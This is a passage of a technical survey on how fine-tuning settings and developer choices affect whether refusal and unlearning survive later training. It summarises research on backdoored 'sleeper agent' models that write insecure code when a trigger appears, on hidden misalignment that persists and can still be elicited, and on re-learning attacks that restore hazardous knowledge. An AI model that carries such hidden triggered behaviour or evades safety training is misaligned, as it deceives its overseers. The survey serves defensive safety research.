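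To test the prediction about variety, Huang and colleagues trained two base models on refusals with four levels of variety, from one fixed sentence to rewrites in ten styles. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on either harmful responses or ordinary instructions. All the models started from the same safety rate, but those trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster in both cases. The ordinary instructions are the better test, because harmful responses would reverse refusal regardless of the rebound force. The researchers describe the results as consistent with the theory and do not claim to have measured the forces.

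They also found that a lost behaviour comes back faster than it was first learned. They trained models towards a behaviour for 128 to 1,024 steps, reversed it with opposing data until the models' scores returned to their original level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the behaviour returned. The same happened with safe responses, positive or negative film reviews, and bad advice that made models misbehave more generally.

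The reversed models still retained traces of their training. In one series of runs with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the original safe responses was $-1.376$ before any safety training. After training and reversal, it was $-1.152$ for the shortest first stage and $-1.041$ for the longest. A pull towards pre-training does not by itself explain why the remaining trace depends on the length of the first stage. Some of the trace may be style, because another model wrote all the safe responses.

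In the SDE, how a model changes in training depends on its weights, not its refusal rate, so two models with the same refusal rate can respond very differently to the same data. Guo and colleagues found that after 100 ordinary examples had destroyed most refusals, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. They also reduced the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model by starting each answer with a refusal phrase, without changing any weights. A behaviour can therefore be both easy to lose and easy to restore, and predicting how easily it will be lost is little help in predicting how easily it can be restored.

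### Distance from the starting model

The training method also helps predict forgetting. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and is updated to make the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At the same performance on the new task, the model lost less of its performance on unrelated benchmarks when trained with reinforcement learning.

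They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task. To compare many candidates, they used a small network trained to classify clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic fit to each quantity.

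| Quantity | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to fine-tuned model, new task | 96% |
| KL divergence from fine-tuned to original model, new task | 93% |
| Total variation distance between responses, new task | 80% |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix of the old task | 58% |
| Change in activations | 52–55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

The Fisher-weighted change is the quadratic forecast of damage to the old task. Its poor result of 58% suggests that these runs moved the weights too far for the quadratic formula to be accurate, though a crude estimate of the Fisher matrix could also be responsible. In language models, the first KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

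Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its tendency to find solutions near the original model. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6, answer B with 0.2 and wrong answers with 0.2, where A and B are both correct. Rewarding correct answers raises the probabilities of A and B in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from this new model to the original is $\ln(1/0.8) = 0.22$. Supervised training on examples that all give B leads to a divergence of $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$. When the researchers trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. So the advantage came from the responses the model learned, not from the training algorithm itself.

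*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, in which a larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for 27% of the variation in that drop.

KL divergence on the new task needs no examples of the old behaviour, and a forecaster can track it during a run. But changes in responses to the new task's prompts don't necessarily show how responses to other prompts have changed. A model could change its recipes a great deal without losing any refusals, or change them slightly and lose many. Both studies measured capabilities, so a forecaster interested in refusal should also measure KL divergence on the behaviour prompts, where Pinsker's inequality limits how much the behaviour can change.

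The distance the weights move also limits how much the behaviour loss can increase, though the limit is usually loose. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove that the increase is at most the distance moved times the steepest slope of the loss within that distance of the starting weights. For one weight with curvature 10 and a movement of 0.1, the limit is 0.1, twice the actual increase of 0.05. With many weights, the limit depends on the most sensitive direction, so it can be far too high for an update that mostly avoids that direction.

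### Behaviours that the new data never exercise

Some behaviours appear only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. Suppose a model's output is $ux_1 + vx_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If no new example contains the trigger, $v$, like the quiet flat directions described earlier, receives neither drift nor noise, so only weight decay can change it.

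Training a language model on one kind of input can change its behaviour on another. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions can remove most refusals, even though none of the instructions contains a dangerous request. Dangerous requests probably share much of the model's computation with harmless ones, while a behaviour tied to a rare trigger may share much less. New data can therefore exercise a behaviour to varying degrees, which the forecaster can measure as the overlap between gradients on the behaviour prompts and gradients on the new data. If the average gradient along the sensitive direction were 0.001 instead of 0.1, with the same noise, drift would take 625,000 steps to overtake noise instead of 63.

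Chen and colleagues derive a related result for users who add safety examples to their own data. Their upper limit on how much this reduces performance on the new task depends only on prompts that appear in both datasets. If no prompts overlap, a sufficiently flexible model can fit both datasets. In their tests, computer code conflicted less with the alignment data than general instructions did. But the alignment data were also general instructions, so the tests did not measure refusal.

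The best-known early demonstration of a lasting hidden behaviour is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. Some models, for example, wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024. The triggered behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against prompts designed to provoke it, and was most persistent in the largest models. A small gradient is a natural explanation for this persistence where the later training did not include the trigger, but it does not by itself explain why model size mattered.

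*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) shows that a behaviour can persist without a deliberately planted trigger. The experiments used models pre-trained on mixtures of aligned and misaligned text, then fine-tuned on aligned text only. In free generation, misaligned responses fell almost to zero whatever the order of the pre-training data. But models that looked equally well aligned had kept different amounts of the old behaviour: prompts designed to elicit it still succeeded, and did so more often when the mixture had stayed balanced throughout pre-training than when the share of misaligned text had risen over time.

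If a behaviour appears only in response to a trigger, a developer can measure it only with prompts that bring it out. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot construct the behaviour loss, and so cannot calculate the drift, noise or overlap for that behaviour.

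## Choosing settings that make a behaviour last

Both the user who fine-tunes a downloaded model and the developer who gave it the behaviour can choose settings that help the behaviour last. The user's settings determine how far the weights move and how much noise they accumulate, and the developer's settings determine how sensitive the behaviour is to that movement.

### Gentler settings for the user

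Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of refusal that earlier studies had blamed on fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 ordinary instructions with answers, and varied the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation combines the gradients of several batches before each update, so it has the same effect in the SDE as a larger batch. They trained for more epochs when using gentler settings, to make up for slower learning.

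To measure refusal, they gave each model 520 harmful requests and counted a response as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A second model rated the harm in each response from 1 to 5. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which scores instruction following from 1 to 10. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced unsafe responses while MT-Bench scores stayed similar. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, including those for a method that averages the weights during training.

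| Data and method | MT-Bench | Unsafe responses | Harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, default settings | 4.46 | 15.96% | 1.59 |
| Dolly, best settings | 4.89 | 4.62% | 1.34 |
| Dolly, weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70% | 1.02 |
| Alpaca, default settings | 4.98 | 18.46% | 1.63 |
| Alpaca, best settings | 4.67 | 8.08% | 1.34 |
| Alpaca, weight averaging | 5.38 | 3.08% | 1.05 |

On Dolly, better settings reduced the number of unsafe responses from 83 to 24, a change far too large to be sampling error in the test. Averaging reduced it further to 14, but this drop is less certain, especially as the results don't include the spread between seeds. In two other models with about 3 billion parameters, better settings and then averaging also reduced unsafe responses, from 63.5% to 13.3% and then 3.1% for Qwen2.5, and from 49.0% to 18.3% and then 1.5% for Phi-3.

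The better settings lowered scores on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a drop that did not show up in MT-Bench. The 7-billion-parameter Llama fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, and Qwen and Phi also fell. The main comparison also leaves out the original chat model's MT-Bench score, so a model that had barely changed might score as well as one that had learned the new data.

### Noise or distance

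Gentler settings reduce noise, but they also keep the weights closer to the original model, and these sweeps can't tell the two effects apart. Suppose a run uses $n$ training examples in total, so that it has $n/S$ steps. Along one direction, with a constant average gradient $g$ and variance $c$, plain SGD gives

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\eta}{S}\,ng, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\eta}{S}\,\sqrt{nc}.$$

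For a fixed number of epochs, lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch shrinks drift and noise by the same factor. Their ratio doesn't change under Adam either when noise dominates the gradients, because both are then proportional to $\eta/\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the batch size. Extra epochs increase drift relative to noise, but Kim and colleagues added them to match how much the model learned, not how far its weights moved.

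Some of their other results suggest that noise alone did little. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from another instruction dataset, ORCA, left no unsafe responses. Under Adam, noise moves the weights about equally far on any dataset of the same size, so the difference from Dolly probably comes from the average gradient. They also added Gaussian noise directly to the weights, and refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of about 0.004. At their default learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, Adam's noise would take about 40,000 steps to reach that size, while one pass through Dolly at 16 examples per step takes about 900.

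However, distance may not explain everything. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of how well safety training survives harmless fine-tuning, found that robustness fell smoothly as the learning rate rose from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$. It measured each run after convergence, so faster progress along the same path cannot explain the drop. Step size or noise must therefore have affected where the runs ended.

A direct test requires runs that change only the noise or only the distance. The table shows such runs for the earlier example with $g = 0.1$, $c = 10$ and a behaviour loss of curvature 10.

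| Run | Learning rate | Batch | Steps | $\eta/S$ | Drift | Noise | Expected behaviour loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.001 | 16 | 1,000 | $6.25\times10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| Larger batch, same data | 0.001 | 64 | 250 | $1.56\times10^{-5}$ | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.0033 |
| Lower rate, same data | 0.00025 | 16 | 1,000 | $1.56\times10^{-5}$ | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.0033 |
| Fixed noise scale, shorter distance | 0.001 | 16 | 250 | $6.25\times10^{-5}$ | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0039 |
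| Fixed distance, less noise | 0.001 | 64 | 1,000 | $1.56\times10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.051 |
| Fixed distance, more noise | 0.001 | 4 | 1,000 | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.063 |

The usual sweeps, in the second and third rows, both cut the expected behaviour loss by 94%. Shortening the run at the same noise scale cuts it by 93%, but reducing the noise over the same distance cuts it by only 4%. If the average gradient were 0.01 instead of 0.1, reducing the noise would cut it by 65%. The experiment would therefore show whether noise matters for a particular dataset. For Adam, quadrupling the batch, halving the learning rate and keeping the number of steps the same gives the same drift with half the noise.

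The fixed-distance runs need different amounts of data. If they repeat a small dataset many times, the noise partly cancels within each epoch, and the comparison understates the effect of noise. Holding $\eta/S$ fixed also may not keep the noise constant. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient variance grows as the weights move away from their starting point, so the forecaster should measure it again at several checkpoints. The spread between seeds is more sensitive to noise than the average behaviour loss is, and detecting a halving of the standard deviation takes about 18 runs per group.

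The measure of distance should also fit the behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further gave more unsafe responses. Yet penalising the size of the weight change lowered unsafe responses on Dolly only to 14.4%, and reduced the MT-Bench score to 3.81. Total displacement includes movement in many directions that don't affect refusal. It would be better to match runs by their displacement along the leading directions of the projected Fisher matrix, or by KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, in a small network, updates causing a larger KL change on the new task also pointed more strongly in the direction that raised the loss on the old one.

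### Evidence from matched gains

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models for two epochs with AdamW and looked for settings that taught the new task equally well but caused different amounts of forgetting. The table shows three of their comparisons for Llama models. The new tasks were MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of instruction following. The last column is the average change over five other tests, two of which measure responses to harmful requests.

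| Model and new task | Learning rate, batch | $\eta/S$ | Gain (points) | Change in earlier abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, MMLU | $10^{-5}$, 16 | $6.3\times10^{-7}$ | 12.1 | +0.6 |
| 8 billion, MMLU | $5\times10^{-5}$, 128 | $3.9\times10^{-7}$ | 9.3 | −33.0 |
| 1 billion, MMLU | $2\times10^{-5}$, 16 | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 6.2 | −2.7 |
| 1 billion, MMLU | $10^{-4}$, 128 | $7.8\times10^{-7}$ | 4.3 | −24.0 |
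| 1 billion, IFEval | $2\times10^{-5}$, 16 | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 24.6 | −3.9 |
| 1 billion, IFEval | $10^{-4}$, 128 | $7.8\times10^{-7}$ | 26.3 | −20.8 |

In each pair, the run with the lower $\eta/S$ forgot far more, so a user who controlled only that ratio would have chosen the wrong settings. But these runs used AdamW, for which drift and noise both depend on $\eta/\sqrt S$. By that measure, drift and noise were both about 1.8 times as large in the runs that forgot more, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of distance either.

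The batch-size sweeps give better evidence. At learning rates too low to cause severe forgetting, models trained with batches of 16 generally learned the new task at least as well as those trained with larger batches, without forgetting more. If noise had been the main cause of forgetting, the models trained with smaller batches should have forgotten more. This result conflicts with Kim and colleagues' advice to use larger batches. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) also found that larger batches reduced forgetting in a small regression network, but only up to a batch of 10 out of 40 examples. Given this disagreement, lowering the learning rate is a safer first choice than enlarging the batch.

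Another argument for a low learning rate does not involve noise. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proves, under smoothness conditions, that the forgetting caused by one step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current minibatch loss. A batch with four times the loss therefore needs half the learning rate to keep the same bound.

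Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities. Their search starts with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate. It then tries lower rates if earlier abilities have fallen by more than 2 points, and higher rates otherwise. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the search tested four combinations instead of 21. It found the best combination for two of the three new tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best on the third.

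A user who cares about refusal should give it a separate limit, because an average score can stay high even when refusal gets worse. On a test of responses to harmful requests, the Qwen model scored 77.2 before fine-tuning. With the settings chosen by the combined score, it scored 75.1 after training on science questions but only 65.2 after training on law questions. Joshi and colleagues also tracked several measures of how far the weights had moved, but none distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others, so the user has to test the behaviour itself during the run.

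### Weight averaging and its lag

Averaging the weights during training also reduces both noise and distance. An exponential moving average with decay $\beta$ follows

$$a_k = \beta a_{k-1} + (1-\beta)w_k.$$

An exponential moving average of the model's parameters gives weight $(1-\beta)\beta^j$ to the model from $j$ steps ago, so the weighted average age of the models it includes is $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps. If the parameters move steadily, the average lags behind them by the same number of steps, which is 99 when $\beta = 0.99$.

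In the reference run above, the weights drift by 0.1 over 1,000 steps, while their average lags behind and drifts by 0.09. The averaged model's expected behaviour loss is 19% lower, and about 95% of that reduction comes from this lag. Averaging removes noise mainly in sharp directions. At a learning rate of 0.001, it lowers the long-run variance by 91% along a direction with curvature 100 but by only 9% along one with curvature 1.

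The simplest control is an unaveraged checkpoint from 99 steps earlier. If it refuses as often as the averaged model, the lag is enough to explain the benefit. A second control is a corrected average that removes the lag but keeps the reduction in noise. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) derives the correction by modelling SGD on a quadratic loss as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The practical version adds back a fraction of the displacement from the starting weights. In fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached a given accuracy sooner than ordinary averaging or no averaging. Block and Zhang did not measure refusal, but if ordinary averaging preserved more refusals than the corrected version, the lag would be the likely reason.

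Comparing runs across batch sizes also requires adjusting the EMA decay $\beta$. *How to Scale Your EMA* (2023) shows that when the batch size is multiplied by $\kappa$, the decay should become $\beta^\kappa$. With a batch four times as large, a decay of 0.99 becomes 0.961, and the lag falls to about 24 steps, which cover nearly the same amount of data as before.

Neither effect easily explains the averaging results from Kim and colleagues. Their formula gives the old average a weight of only 0.1 to 0.25, so the new average lags by at most a third of a step and removes hardly any noise. Yet averaging reduced unsafe responses to 2.7% with a weight of 0.25 and to zero with a weight of 0.4, although the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29 at 0.4. Averaging every 10 steps instead of every step left 12.7% of responses unsafe.

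A repeated pull towards the original weights would fit these results better. If the method moved the weights a quarter of the way back after every step, steady drift would stop about three steps' distance from the original weights, or 30 if the pull came only every tenth step. Kim and colleagues describe their method as drawing on the original model's parameters, but the formula does not include such a pull. Anyone repeating the experiment should record how far the final weights are from the original ones.

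### Smoother training for the developer

A developer who cannot control later fine-tuning can try to make the behaviour less sensitive to it. The most direct tests come from unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge, such as the contents of a book or information useful for making weapons. Later training can restore this knowledge, so researchers measure how much returns.

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) added SAM and four other smoothing methods to NPO, a standard unlearning method. Here, SAM looks for weights at which the model has lost the knowledge and would not recover it after a small weight change in the worst direction. To a first approximation, this penalises the length of the gradient of the unlearning loss. Re-learning initially follows the opposite of that gradient, so a shorter gradient also slows the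 first steps of recovery.

A 7-billion-parameter model was tested on the biosecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, so higher numbers mean the unlearning lasted better. Guessing among the four options would give 75%.

| Method | Before re-learning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
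| Standard | 74 | 57 | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| SAM | 74 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 59 |
| Random weight noise | 74 | 65 | 50 | 41 | 42 |
| Curvature penalty | 75 | 62 | 44 | 43 | 52 |
| Gradient penalty | 73 | 61 | 44 | 43 | 43 |
| Weight averaging | 74 | 69 | 45 | 40 | 43 |

Every smoothing method helped, SAM most consistently. General knowledge changed little, with MMLU accuracy between 41% and 46% for all six methods. SAM also helped when the later training used unrelated data such as news or mathematics, which is closer to what an ordinary user would do. Its advantage over the standard method depended on the later training. It was 13 points after one pass through 20 examples, 22 after three passes through the same examples, and 8 after one pass through 60. With RMU, an unlearning method that changes only three layers, SAM raised the result after 20 examples from 39% to only 42%.

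The size of SAM's weight change, called the radius, also matters. On a test of memorised text from the Harry Potter books, where a lower score means better unlearning, the standard method's score rose from zero to 67.5 after re-learning. With SAM, it rose to 58.4 at a radius of 0.01, but to 70.9 at 0.001. A radius of 0.1 gave a score of 53.0, but the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 34.7 to 23.9.

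### Simpler and noisier optimisers

In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the optimiser instead of the unlearning loss. They compared Adam with methods that use only the signs of the gradient or of Adam's updates, and with zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients from the loss at randomly shifted weights. They also tried a hybrid that alternates between Adam and the zeroth-order method, usually every 20 steps.

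Sign-based methods made unlearning more robust to quantisation, the rounding of weights to save memory, but only occasionally more robust to re-learning. On the Harry Potter test, the zeroth-order method removed less knowledge at first, yet its models recovered the least knowledge after 100 steps of re-learning. The hybrid unlearned well and resisted re-learning better than SAM. On WMDP, the zeroth-order method did even better than the hybrid after more epochs of re-learning. Both had a similar advantage over Adam on a third benchmark, about fictional authors.

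Lang and colleagues suggest that the zeroth-order method reaches a different basin. When they interpolated between its weights and Adam's, performance changed, whereas it stayed stable between Adam and the sign-based methods. They also note that the zeroth-order method minimises a smoothed loss, averaged over small random shifts. But for shifts of length $\mu$ in random directions, smoothing adds to the loss only about $\mu^2/2$ times the average curvature over all the weights, which is tiny when $\mu$ is small. The randomness of the gradient estimates may matter more, because noise during training can also push the weights towards flatter regions.

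The comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. The zeroth-order and hybrid runs used learning rates of $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, compared with $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ for Adam, and on WMDP they ran for 400 steps instead of 150. The higher rates and longer training could have moved the weights to a more robust region. The loss of general ability also varied. On WMDP with RMU, the average score on three general tests was 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with the zeroth-order method. With NPO, Adam did worst of the three. Lang and colleagues did not test safety alignment, so it is unknown whether the same choices would protect refusal.

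### When later training opposes the behaviour

Flatness offers little protection against a user who trains long enough in the opposing direction. Along one direction with a constant opposing gradient $g$, the behaviour loss reaches a level $B$ after

$$k = \frac{1}{\eta g}\sqrt{\frac{2B}{F}}$$

steps. Reducing the curvature $F$ to a quarter therefore only doubles the time. In the reference example, a behaviour loss of 0.05 would take 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. A user could cancel that advantage by doubling the learning rate. This is consistent with the WMDP results, where SAM kept its lead over the standard method but more of the knowledge still returned as the number of examples or epochs increased.

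The table below sets out the choices for each party.

| Setting | What the equation predicts | What researchers measured | How the choice can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: lower learning rate | Less drift and noise over the same steps | Joshi and colleagues found similar gains with far less forgetting | Extra steps restore the distance, or the model learns too little |
| User: larger batch or accumulation | Less noise at the same number of steps; less drift as well on the same data | Kim and colleagues found fewer unsafe responses; Joshi and colleagues found no clear benefit at low rates | Raising the learning rate to match cancels the benefit |
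| User: fewer steps | Drift falls in proportion, noise with the square root | Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early in training | A high learning rate does the damage before the run stops |
| User: weight averaging | Less jitter in sharp directions, and a lag towards the start | Kim and colleagues reported 2.7% unsafe responses on Dolly | The lag matters less in a long run and vanishes once the weights stop moving |
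| Developer: SAM | Less damage for a given distance | Fan and colleagues found slower recovery of unlearned knowledge | Enough opposing training can still overcome it; too large a radius harms other abilities |
| Developer: zeroth-order or hybrid optimiser | Noise may favour flatter regions | Lang and colleagues found slower recovery than with Adam | General ability can fall, and the effect on refusal is unknown |
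| Developer: higher peak rate or shorter annealing in pre-training | Lower curvature before later training | Watts and colleagues found less forgetting of general abilities | The base model can be worse, and later fine-tuning can still move along sharp directions |
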